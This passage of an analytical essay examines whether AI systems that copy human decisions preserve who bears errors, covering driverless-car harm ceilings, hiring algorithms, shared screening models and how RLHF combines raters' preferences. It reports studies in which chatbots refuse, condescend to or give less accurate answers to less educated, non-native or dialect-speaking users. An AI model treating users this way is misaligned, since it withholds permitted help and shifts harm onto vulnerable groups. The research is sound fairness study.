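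Because crashes are rare, a fleet that harmed no car occupants would need to drive about 75 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its rate of harming them was below 4 per 100 million miles. The Waymo study that the British government cites covered 56.7 million miles. For a group that human drivers harm 100 times less often, the fleet would need to drive 7.5 billion miles, which supports the government's doubts about numerical targets.

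### Sharing the gains by bargaining

Option D leaves people in cars no better or worse off and gives all the improvement to pedestrians. If both groups should gain, designers could borrow a method from John Nash's analysis of negotiations in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). If either side refuses a deal, both get a fallback called the *disagreement point*. For driverless cars, a natural fallback is that people carry on driving.

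Nash set out conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet. No other agreement should be better for both sides, and sides in identical positions should get identical results. The units in which each side measures its gains should not matter, nor should removing an option that the sides would not have chosen anyway. He proved that the only method meeting all these conditions is to maximise the product of the two sides' gains. If human drivers harm *b₁* people on foot and *b₂* in cars, and a new design harms *p* and *c*, the quantity to maximise is

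(*b₁* − *p*) × (*b₂* − *c*)

The proof assumes that the sides can also agree on mixtures of the options, so applying it to four separate cars is an approximation. The table shows the results for two baselines, the original and its mirror image.

| | Gains from (6, 4) | Product | Gains from (4, 6) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 3 and 2 | 6 | 1 and 4 | 4 |
| Option B | 6 and −0.5 | not acceptable | 4 and 1.5 | 6 |
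| Option C | 3.4 and 1.4 | 4.76 | 1.4 and 3.4 | 4.76 |
| Option D | 5.2 and 0 | 0 | 3.2 and 2 | 6.4 |

The bargain is Option A from the original baseline but Option D from its mirror image, although the same four cars are available. Minimising total harm under the ceilings also depends on the baseline. The result is D from (6, 4) but B from (4, 6), where B's 4.5 harms to people in cars are an improvement. The old pattern of harm therefore affects the new one even if nobody wants to preserve it.

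Bargaining makes the influence of the starting point hard to defend. Pedestrians end up with 3 harms if they began with 6, but with 0.8 if they began with 4. They get a worse deal when they begin in more danger because they lose more if the talks fail. John Rawls objected to this kind of reasoning, arguing that sharing benefits according to each side's "threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. Nash was working out what rational bargainers could expect, which may be quite different from what they deserve.

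Another drawback is that the choice doesn't depend on the units used to measure each group's injuries. If each injury to a pedestrian is twice as serious as an injury to a passenger, every product in the table doubles, so the choice stays the same. A regulator would normally want to give more serious injuries more weight.

### Which groups count

Whether an option passes the rule can depend on how the designer groups people. Suppose Option D harms 4 people in cars, the same number as human drivers do, but the number harmed in front seats falls from 3 to 2.5 while the number harmed in back seats rises from 1 to 1.5. Option D passes if people in cars are one group and fails if front and back seats are separate groups. Developers could look for a grouping that makes their car pass, and opponents could look for one that makes it fail. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues,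 2018) describes how a system can treat men and women equally, and each race equally, while treating a particular combination of race and sex badly. The paper proposes searching a very large collection of subgroups for such cases. But its measure gives less weight to disparities in smaller subgroups, so the smallest subgroups are still the least protected.

Arbitrary boundaries do the most damage if a developer draws them after seeing the results. A regulator could publish the list of groups beforehand and choose them for reasons unconnected with any one car, such as existing legal protection or how easily their members are injured. It also matters whether people can change groups. An adult who sits in the back today may sit in the front tomorrow, so the two risks tend to even out, but small children nearly always sit in the back, and a wheelchair user can't choose to be a different kind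 of pedestrian. Keeping the system close to human behaviour gives some protection to groups that nobody thought to list, but it only limits their risk to a multiple of the human rate.

### Small groups and the burden of proof

If no group may be made worse off, harm to one small group can also block an improvement that helps almost everyone. For example, a car might cut the number of people harmed from 10 to 5 but raise the number of horse riders harmed from 0.010 to 0.011. This strict rule would prohibit selling the car, so 5 more people would be harmed to avoid an increase of 0.001 among horse riders.

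Engineers can often avoid making any group worse off, for instance by making the car give horses more room or by keeping it off country lanes until it does. If they can't, the word "disproportionate" in Principle 6 seems to allow a sensible exception rather than create a loophole. It would be better for a regulator to state the exception explicitly, with a maximum permitted increase in risk and perhaps compensation or a time limit, than to let manufacturers decide what "disproportionate" means.

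Scarce data create a harder problem, because so few crashes involve horse riders that it is difficult to prove whether a car makes them worse off. Requiring developers to prove that no group is worse off could block every car even if riders are in no danger, but shifting the burden of proof to objectors would leave riders unprotected. Regulators can reduce the problem with evidence that accumulates faster than crashes do, such as near misses, passing distances and tests with dummy horses. Many respondents to the call for evidence asked for near-miss reports, though several from industry considered them neither useful nor practical.

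### Unequal starting points

Ceilings based on past risks are higher for groups that people have treated badly. Because the managers in the previous section wrongly rejected nobody from Group 1, the rule would force the employer to make all 10 of its unavoidable wrongful rejections in Group 2. This would halve the old injustice, but the same group would still suffer it.

A defender of the rule can reply that a ceiling doesn't stop anyone from helping the worse-off group. Option D cuts harm to pedestrians from 6 to 0.8, well below the figure for people in cars. That reply works for cars because better technology reduces the total harm, but it doesn't work when the number of jobs is fixed. For jobs, the defender has to change the baseline and base the ceilings on careful and fair managers, much as the British draft bases them on careful drivers. If such managers would have rejected 5 qualified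 applicants from each group, the employer may do the same. But these managers are imaginary, so the ceilings would no longer be based on what people actually do. The employer would have to decide what counts as fair hiring before applying the rule, which was supposed to avoid that dispute.

A policy of ceilings must also cover later versions of a machine. If each new model had to leave every group at least as safe as the last one did, the first choice would be very hard to reverse. Once Option D was on the road, none of the other three designs could replace it, because A and C harm more pedestrians and B harms more people in cars. The same would be true if a manufacturer had started with any of the others. Keeping the original human ceilings avoids this problem, but it allows a software update to raise harms to pedestrians from 0.8 back to 3, years after they got used to safer streets.

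## Does copying human decisions copy the human distribution of errors?

Anchoring requires a machine that reproduces the human distribution of errors, and the obvious way to build one is to copy human decisions. St George's Hospital Medical School in London did this in the 1970s. Dr Franglen, a member of staff, studied how the school's selectors chose applicants for interview and wrote a program to do the same. He adjusted it until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selectors' scores. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection.

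In 1988 Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. Lowry and Macpherson (1988) explained in *A blot on the profession*, an editorial in the British Medical Journal, that the application form didn't ask about race, so the program inferred it from surnames and places of birth. It then gave women and ethnic minority applicants a lower chance of an interview, whatever their academic record. As many as 60 of the school's 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. Lowry and Macpherson stressed that the program had only copied the selectors' bias.

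The copy was less exact than this suggests. The school interviewed about 500 of its 2,000 applicants. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, the program and the selectors would have agreed on about 386 of those 500 people if the correlation was 0.90, and about 420 if it was 0.95. On that assumption, some 80 to 114 people a year whom the selectors would have interviewed lost their interview to someone else, more than the 60 who may have suffered discrimination. Some of these changes would also have happened if the selectors had met on a different day. The correlation doesn't show whether the people who lost out were mostly women, mostly from minorities or a random mix. St George's is strong evidence that a copy can reproduce discrimination, but not that it reproduces the whole distribution of errors.

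### Asking for facts and asking for judgments

Copying human decisions can go wrong before training starts, when people label the examples. For *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues invented four rules: a dress code, a policy on school meals, a code for dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. One group of participants never saw the rule and only said whether each feature was present, and the researchers counted a violation if a participant reported any of the three. Another group read the rule and said whether the item broke it. There were 2,000 images or comments for each rule, and 20 people from each group judged every item.

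Asking people for facts and asking them for a verdict should give the same answer, but asking for facts produced more violations under all four rules. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. People who knew the rule also reported 11 of the 12 features less often, so they seem to have given the benefit of the doubt. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest this may be because a mistaken verdict can harm someone, while a factual mistake only misdescribes the world.

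Models trained on the factual labels wrongly reported violations more often than models trained on people's verdicts. Using the factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as discarding 50–95% of the training data. The participants were online workers applying made-up rules. The models are old, but newer ones would not remove the problem, because a better model would only learn the wrong labels more precisely.

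This kind of harshness can change who bears the errors, because it mostly affects borderline cases. Suppose a school has two groups of 1,000 pupils, and 50 in each clearly break the dress code. Another 100 pupils in the first group and 300 in the second wear something borderline. Teachers punish all the clear violations and 20% of the borderline cases, which comes to 70 pupils in the first group and 110 in the second. A model that punishes 40% of the borderline cases punishes 90 and 170, which doubles the gap between the groups from 40 pupils to 80. Whether this happens in practice depends on how the borderline cases are divided between groups. In a preliminary check on the online comments, the increase in predicted violations was only slightly larger for comments that mentioned women than for those that mentioned men.

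A developer can also choose a label that measures something else, such as the cost of a patient's care instead of how ill the patient is.

### Inconsistent judges and missing outcomes

Human judges often disagree, and a model trained to predict their decisions tends to remove the disagreement. Suppose 100 qualified applicants, 50 from each of two groups, each see one examiner chosen at random. The examiners wrongly reject 40% of the first group and 60% of the second, or 20 and 30 people. A model with no useful information about the applicants beyond their group will match the examiners most often if it always gives each group's more common decision, so it accepts everyone in the first group and rejects everyone in the second. The total is still 50 wrong rejections, but the second group's share has risen from 60% to 100%.

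A program could preserve the human distribution by rejecting 40% of one group and 60% of the other at random. But it would agree with the examiners only 52% of the time, compared with 60% for the program that always gives the common answer. Training for agreement therefore favours the second program, even though it copies the distribution less faithfully. Training a chatbot on raters' feedback can similarly exaggerate their most common preferences.

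Records of past decisions also leave out what would have happened to the people who were refused. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, models a company whose data show only whether each candidate received an offer. Someone who was never interviewed therefore looks the same as someone who failed. Recruiters repeatedly choose between two types of candidate and pick the better type, Type 1, with probability *q*. If *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the two types' chances of passing an interview, the program learns

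apparent success of Type 1 = *q* × *p*₁

apparent success of Type 0 = (1 − *q*) × *p*₀

and always picks whichever is higher. The table uses invented pass rates of 60% for Type 1 and 40% for Type 0.

| How often recruiters pick Type 1 | Apparent success, Type 1 | Apparent success, Type 0 | How often the program picks Type 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.0% | 32.0% | 0% |
| 39% | 23.4% | 24.4% | 0% |
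| 41% | 24.6% | 23.6% | 100% |

The program never reproduces what the recruiters did. If they pick Type 1 less than 40% of the time, the program is completely biased against Type 1. If they pick it slightly more often than that, the program eliminates the bias, because the recruiters' inconsistency has given Type 1 enough chances to succeed. Real programs use many features and are rarely this extreme, but it can be just as hard to predict whether they will increase or reduce the bias.

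Cowgill also ran an experiment at a large company hiring software engineers. In randomly chosen cases, a program trained on past interview results overrode the human screeners and sent candidates they would have rejected to interviews. These candidates were 14% more likely to pass a double-blind interview and get an offer than those whom both the program and the screeners chose. The program also selected more women, members of racial minorities and people without a referral or a degree from an elite college. The gains were largest among candidates whom screeners usually rejected but judged inconsistently.

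This is good for applicants, but it means the program fails to imitate the recruiters. Cowgill's model also implies that a program fits past data best when the recruiters were consistently biased, and rather poorly when it could reduce their bias the most. A company that chooses the program with the best fit may therefore get the one that copies the most discrimination.

Leaving rejected candidates out of the data doesn't solve the problem. If recruiters interviewed one college's graduates only if their cover letters were exceptional, and the data don't include the letters, a program trained on the data will overestimate the college's other graduates.

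### Ten employers and one model

When many institutions use the same model, the distribution of errors can change even if the model's error rate equals the human rate. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified person is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they share a model that gives all ten the same answer about each applicant, the chance is 10%. The table shows the average results for 1,000 qualified people who apply to all ten employers.

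| Wrong rejections per person | Ten independent employers | Ten employers with one model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 349 people | 900 people |
| One | 387 | 0 |
| Two to nine | 264 | 0 |
| All ten | Almost certainly 0 | 100 |

Each column contains 1,000 wrong rejections. The shared model wrongly rejects 100 people instead of 651, but it leaves those 100 with no offers. An audit by group could easily miss this. If each group were represented among the 100 in proportion to its size, each group's error rate would still be 10%, and the change would satisfy the no-group-worse-off rule.

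Employers can also lose when they share an algorithm. In a 2021 model by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, two firms each hire one person in turn. Each firm may prefer a shared algorithm because it is more accurate than the firm's own, yet the two hires can be worse on average than if both firms had used their own. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) explain that independent judgments collectively contain more information. They also discuss Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman's 2022 warning about "algorithmic leviathans", systems that could shut the same people out of opportunities everywhere.

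*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in 4.2 million real applications from 2018 to 2022. Every employer used screening software from the same vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position then recommended or rejected them. On average, the models rejected 41.8% of applications. If they had rejected people independently, I roughly estimate that about 1 in 6,000 people who applied for ten positions would have been rejected for all ten. The actual figure was 4%. My estimate may exaggerate the difference because some positions are harder to get than others, but 4% was also higher than a baseline that used each position's own rejection rate.

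For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The pattern of rejections was close to what would be expected if each company had decided independently. This suggests that older screening methods spread rejections more widely, but the comparison is imperfect because the invented applicants were designed to be about equally appealing, while real applicants include some whom most employers would reject for good reasons. The pymetrics data also record rejections, not errors, so some of the 4% may have been unsuited to all ten jobs.

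When the vendor ran 939 sampled applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant was recommended by at least 52, so these people were not unemployable according to the software. But applicants would have to apply for about 25 related positions to bring the chance of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models were independent.

### Different language models, similar mistakes

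Even if employers each buy a different model, the models' errors may not be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

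Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that ranked résumés with various language models and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen independently and at random, 0.3% would have got no interview. Some résumés were probably poor, so 0.3% is not a sensible target, but applicants clearly did not get 20 separate chances, even though the firms used different brands of model.

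In a newer experiment, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, compared ten open models before and after their developers refined them (the *base* and *post-trained* versions). Each model read a job advertisement and two profiles, and chose one candidate to call back. The researchers varied one candidate's name to suggest race and sex, and the graduation date to suggest age. They counted that candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other candidate most of the time.

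The base versions excluded 5.6% of candidates and the post-trained versions excluded 17.3%. If each model had chosen between candidates by coin toss, the figure would have been about 1.1%. Much of the increase probably came from greater agreement about skills and qualifications, which is what an employer wants. But post-training also reduced older candidates' callback rates by 3.6 percentage points, and eight of the ten models shifted in this direction. The post-trained versions excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones.

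Further training can thus move systems from several companies away from their starting patterns in the same direction. Bone and colleagues did not give the same profiles to human recruiters, so their results don't show which version is closer to the human distribution. The profiles were also simpler than real résumés.

### When the number of places is fixed

Hedden and Raghavan think critics exaggerate the danger of shared models. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people will be left without a job whether or not the firms use the same algorithm. Rejection by one firm doesn't mean rejection by all, because the next firm chooses from the candidates who remain. Separate algorithms can also leave a candidate without a job, since someone might come second in every firm's ranking.

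They add that discrimination may be easier to detect and correct in one shared algorithm than in many. St George's gives this some support, because investigators could examine the explicit penalty in the school's program, which was probably easier than reconstructing how each selector had felt about foreign surnames.

The argument about numbers is correct, but Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared algorithm will probably leave different people without jobs. Anyone who wants to preserve the human distribution would already count that as a change. The argument also depends on the number of places being fixed, which is not true of loans or diagnoses. If ten doctors rely on the same program and it misses a patient's cancer, a second opinion is of little use, and no other patient benefits from the mistake.

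### Copying mistakes on purpose

Machines can copy many human errors if they are designed to. Maia, a chess program introduced in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), predicts the moves, including mistakes, that human players make at a chosen skill level. Its designers trained it on games from the website Lichess and left out the search through future moves that strong chess programs normally use. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) still treated Maia as the state of the art for this task.

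An AI built to copy human decisions can still miss some human habits. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) reports that Maia, a chess program built to copy human moves, matches more than half of them, although a player has over 30 moves to choose from on average. In games where Maia shared control with a stronger program, Leela, it favored captures, checks and castling, as humans do. Humans also tend to avoid moving pieces backwards, but Maia avoided this no more than Leela did.

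Chess is also an unusually easy case. Lichess has recorded every move, good and bad, in an enormous number of games, and stronger programs can identify the mistakes. A hospital or employer rarely has anything comparable. In practice, anchoring would require designers to measure the existing pattern of errors and build a system to match it, so it is less hands-off than it can seem.

### How to tell whether a copy is faithful

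A program can agree with people on most decisions and still distribute its errors differently. If 50 of 1,000 applicants belong to a small minority, a program could reverse every human decision about them and still agree with the human selectors 95% of the time. A better test would be to give the same cases and the same question to the program and to two separate panels of people, then compare all their answers with the best available evidence of what was right. The tester could then count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections for each group of applicants.

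Comparing the two panels would also show how closely a faithful copy should match people. Suppose each panel is wrong on 10% of cases and both are wrong on 4%. A program that is wrong on the same 10% as the first panel has copied that panel, but it agrees with the panel far more than another group of people would. A program that behaved like a third panel would share errors with each panel on about 4% of cases. The tester should also check cases on which people often disagree, to see whether the program varies its answers or always gives the majority answer.

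Testers need to look at individual decision-makers as well as totals. Across all the pymetrics positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the usual US threshold of 0.8. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found that 10.6% of positions fell below the threshold for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin. Testers should also follow people across institutions, count how many times each person is rejected, and compare those counts with the counts under human decision-makers.

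Missing outcomes are the hardest to measure, because somebody has to give a chance to people who would otherwise be refused. An employer, for example, can interview a random sample of rejected applicants at modest cost. Without such a sample, it can't tell how many of its past refusals were mistakes, so it doesn't know the distribution of human errors that an AI system trained to copy its decisions is supposed to match.

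## Chatbots: whose preferences and whose mistakes does feedback training keep?

A chatbot's developer has a harder problem than an employer checking past refusals, because the same answer can be good for one user and bad for another. RLHF gives each answer a single score, so it has to combine the judgments of people who disagree rather than simply reproduce their distribution. How it combines them determines whose preferences count.

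### From many judgments to one score

The first section's formula for comparisons, P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), is called the *Bradley–Terry model*. It gives each answer one score *r* for all raters and treats their disagreement as noise around a shared opinion.

Suppose that 70% of users gain 1 unit of benefit from getting A instead of B, and the other 30% lose 5. If everyone picks the answer that is better for them, A wins 70% of comparisons. The reward model fits these results by scoring A about 0.85 above B, since ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. But the average effect of giving people A is

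0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−5) = −0.8

so users as a whole would be better off with B. The scores would be the same if the minority lost 0.1 or 500, because a comparison records which answer a person prefers but not by how much.

Further training can then increase the majority's advantage. If the base policy gave A and B equally often and the KL penalty has strength β = 1, the trained model gives A 70% of the time, which happens to match the raters' split. With β = 0.1, it gives A 99.98% of the time.

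*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot with the same problem. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grants less, which helps most of them slightly and hurts poorer students a great deal.

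Asking users to rate how much each answer helped them would avoid this, because scores fitted to such ratings converge on the average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover that average from comparisons alone. They also prove that standard preference learning ranks answers by average benefit if, roughly speaking, people's hidden differences vary in the same way for every answer. The danger comes mainly from answers that matter far more to some people than to others. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

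Inconsistent choices help the reward model favour the better option, as long as people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If each person's choices follow the logistic curve, the majority in the example picks A 73% of the time and the minority picks it 0.7% of the time, so A wins only 51% of comparisons. If choices were noisier, so that every gain and loss counted half as much, A would win 46% and the reward model would correctly favour B.

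Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use this idea to calculate how badly a method can serve the average user. They define *distortion* as the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit users get, so a distortion of 2 means users get half of what they could. Let *k* measure how closely people's choices follow their benefits. If each person makes one comparison and *k* is large, every method has a worst-case distortion of at least about *k*/2. RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about *k*, and it can grow exponentially with *k* when the model must stay close to its base policy. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) points out that the exponential result depends on comparing answers mostly with ones the base policy rarely gives. RLHF would probably do better if raters compared answers the model is likely to give.

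### Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there are more than two answers, standard preference learning ranks them by a form of *Borda count*, which is an answer's average chance of beating another answer. In the table, 55 of 100 users rank three answers X, Y, Z, and the other 45 rank them Y, Z, X.

| | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
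| Y | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Z | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

A majority prefers X to each of the other answers, but Y gets the highest score because nobody ranks it last. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over those with narrower but stronger support. Critics object that this rewards blandness. In this example it protects the 45% who rank X last, whereas the minority in the two-answer example got nothing. RLHF therefore doesn't consistently favour either majorities or minorities.

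The result also depends on which answers are compared. Without Z, X would beat Y by 55 to 45. Language models tend to produce many wordings of the same answer. If the comparisons included nine versions of X that users liked equally, each version would average 51% and Y would average 50.5%, so X would win even though no one's preferences had changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but a developer using it must decide when two answers count as similar.

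Developers can change the voting rule without noticing. Many replace a split vote with the majority's choice before training, which produces the *Copeland rule*, a ranking of answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. Under this rule, X would come first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF also respects majorities if only one evaluator labels each comparison. The raters may also not resemble the users. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a model trained on the pooled choices of unrepresentative contractors does not optimise for society's preferences.

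### Other ways to combine people's judgments

Researchers have proposed several alternatives. The table shows their effects in the original example, where 70% of users gain 1 from A and 30% lose 5. All gains and losses are relative to giving everyone B.

| Method | Who gets A | Effect on the 70% | Effect on the 30% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with a weak KL penalty | Nearly everyone | +1 | −5 | −0.8 |
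| Nash learning | Everyone | +1 | −5 | −0.8 |
| Matching the spread of preferences | Everyone, 70% of the time | +0.7 | −3.5 | −0.56 |
| Reward for the worst-served group | Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Different answers for different groups | Only the 70% | +1 | 0 | +0.7 |

*Nash learning* looks for a model whose answers no rival model would beat on average in people's comparisons. If three answers beat one another in a circle, the model mixes them, but if a majority prefers one answer to all the others, it always gives that one. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method achieves the lowest possible worst-case distortion. That guarantee covers the average user over all possible populations, so it doesn't help the minority in this population. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) offers training formulas for other voting rules, including Copeland's. Developers could use them to choose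 a rule openly, though some rules with attractive properties make training less stable.

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) sort raters into groups with similar preferences, fit a reward model to each group, and keep training the chatbot on the score of whichever group it currently serves worst. They found that an ordinary reward model predicted two groups' choices about equally well when the groups were the same size. When one group was ten times larger, the model correctly predicted 71.6% of the larger group's choices and 42% of the smaller group's, which is worse than guessing.

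In one test, a chatbot trained on such lopsided data beat the original model 56% of the time by the larger group's standards and 45% by the smaller group's. MaxMin-RLHF scored 57.8% and 55.6%, so the smaller group gained without any apparent loss to the larger one. However, GPT-4 both simulated the raters and judged the results, and the test used only 50 questions.

MaxMin-RLHF also needs more than one comparison per person. With only one, a developer can't tell whether everybody is indifferent between two answers or half the population strongly prefers each, as Halpern and colleagues explain. Two can be enough under some conditions. A more basic objection is that the method gives the worst-served group a veto. If switching from B to A gained 99% of users 1 each and lost the other 1% 0.1 each, MaxMin-RLHF would still choose B.

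Matching the spread of people's preferences is the closest of these proposals to anchoring. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a version called population-proportional alignment, which keeps minority views from disappearing but leaves to chance whether each user gets the majority's answer or the minority's. In the example, people in the minority still get the wrong answer 70% of the time. On factual questions, a chatbot that matched people's answers would repeat a myth as often as people believe it. One advantage of matching is that raters have no reason to lie if the system picks a random person's favourite answer. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this rule as its main example of a system that resists manipulation. Under Borda count, by contrast, raters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

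Giving different groups different answers avoids most of the conflict. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method that does this even when groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. This means it got about 93% of the benefit that the best single policy for that group could have provided, instead of 78%. The method requires knowing which groups each user belongs to, and it doesn't help when one user's answer affects other people, as when someone asks for help with a misleading advertisement.

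### Who gets the worse answers

A system that knows who its users are may also treat some of them worse. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 on multiple-choice questions preceded by short user biographies. On a test of common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. Claude refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.61% without a biography. Many of its refusals to less educated users were condescending, and some mocked their English. The other two models had no such gap in refusals. The biographies were rather caricatured, and few users introduce themselves this way.

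Models can also respond to a writer's dialect. According to *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), training on human feedback weakened openly expressed stereotypes about African Americans but not the hidden ones that African American English triggered.

Newer models still have some of these problems. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave models the same reasoning problems in standard American English and African American English. Every model family, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did worse on the African American English versions. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, a 2026 audit of six models, found that the emotion a model detected in a post changed with the dialect in 13% to 48% of cases. This was true even after the researchers filtered out posts whose meaning might have shifted in translation.

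Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested 34 open models on writing requests that they had translated from Chinese into English of varying fluency. They rated each request from 1 to 4 on several aspects of fluency. One extra point on an aspect was associated with an answer 0.04 to 0.14 points better on a five-point scale, while a tenfold increase in model size was associated with a gain of about 0.21 points. Another model judged the answers, and its ratings agreed only moderately with people's. But when requests had similar meanings, better grammar was associated with slightly worse answers.

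Differences between countries can be much larger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday US culture but 12% of those about Ethiopian culture.

The gap between languages in how often chatbots refuse medical questions has nearly closed. *HealMed* (2026) measured refusals in nine languages. GPT-4o never refused in English but refused 1.5% of questions in Swahili and 2% in Zulu. The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall, and Gemini-3-Flash refused none. But a model that always answers may still be wrong more often in Zulu than in English.

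Another gap has partly reversed. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two open models to complete sentences on sensitive subjects such as race and religion. The models refused more often when users said they were Black, but almost never refused requests in African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. Answers to dialect requests were also slightly closer to the reference text, though more negative in tone. The study used one fixed request per dialect, so real speakers might get different results. Still, it suggests that the same group can face more or fewer refusals depending on whether users state their identity or write in dialect.

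### Copied errors and added errors

A gap in a finished chatbot could come from human writing, from the developer's choice of training data or from feedback training. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, come closest to separating these sources. They examined every public training stage of ten families of open models and measured how far replies took on features of the user's English. On their scale, 0 means the replies did not adapt and 1 means they differed as much as the requests did.

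Before any chatbot training, the model OLMo-2-7B scored 0.171 for British spelling and only 0.022 for African American English. After training on example answers and then on preferences, it scored 0.058 and roughly zero. The model had therefore learned to favour the more prestigious variety from its original training text, and later training added the habit of answering nearly everyone in standard English.

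Even so, in all ten families, preference training favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish, once Kou and colleagues had adjusted for how likely each reply already was. They devised this test after registering their plans. The analysis they had planned showed the same preference in nine families but gave a clear result in only two. A standard-English reply is not always a mistake, since many dialect speakers may prefer one.

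Other errors probably come from how developers select text. Haq and Saldías report earlier findings that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major training datasets, partly because automated quality filters remove it disproportionately. A model may therefore misunderstand a dialect that its speakers understand, and that error is hardly a copy of a human one. The hidden stereotypes, by contrast, look copied from people. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, found dialect bias in models' judgments about housing that resembles long-documented human discrimination.

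Reward models may add errors of their own. *Rejected Dialects* (2025), as cited by Haq and Saldías, found that reward models were about 4% less accurate on texts in African American English. Yang found a less consistent pattern, with reward models favouring individual words from the dialect but often penalising it in full answers, depending on the model and task. Because a reward model scores every answer with the same limited formula, fitting most comparisons well can force it to get others wrong. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model may score one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second.

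The extra refusals for users who say they are Black also seem to come from safety training, although Haq and Saldías did not test the models before that training. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that raters who know little about a subject reward answers that confirm what they already believe, which could teach models to give less accurate answers to less educated users.

Correcting an error for some people can create new ones for others. Kou and colleagues added training examples that rewarded replies in the user's dialect. With enough of them, the model adapted more, but it also began to use dialect features in replies to people who had written in standard English. A balanced set of examples, which also penalised overdoing the dialect or imposing it on others, improved adaptation without a detectable increase in dialect for standard-English users. This is close to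 the no-group-worse-off rule, but it concerns style, and Kou and colleagues tested only one small model.

### Does feedback training anchor or reallocate?

Most of these studies compare how a model treats two groups, without comparing that to how people would have treated them. To find out whether feedback training preserves the human distribution, researchers would have to run the previous section's test at each stage of training, giving people and the model the same cases.

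Suppose human advisers give wrong answers to 10% of native speakers and 15% of non-native speakers. The base model is wrong 12% and 18% of the time, and the chatbot is wrong 4% and 9% of the time after feedback training. If the groups are the same size, non-native speakers get 60% of the wrong answers from both the human advisers and the base model, but 69% of those from the chatbot. Feedback training would then have shifted a larger share of the errors onto non-native speakers, even though both groups get fewer wrong answers than they did from people. Auditors who looked only at the chatbot would find that non-native speakers get more than twice as many wrong answers as native speakers, and might wrongly conclude that the chatbot had simply copied human bias.

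Researchers could test whether the choice of raters affects which users bear a chatbot's errors by training copies of one base model on feedback from different panels, with everything else the same. Each rater should make several comparisons and say how much the difference matters, so that researchers can tell a mild majority preference from a serious loss to a minority. If changing the panel moved errors from one group of users to another, developers would be deciding who bears those errors whenever they hire raters.

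## Driving: do safer machines change who gets hurt?

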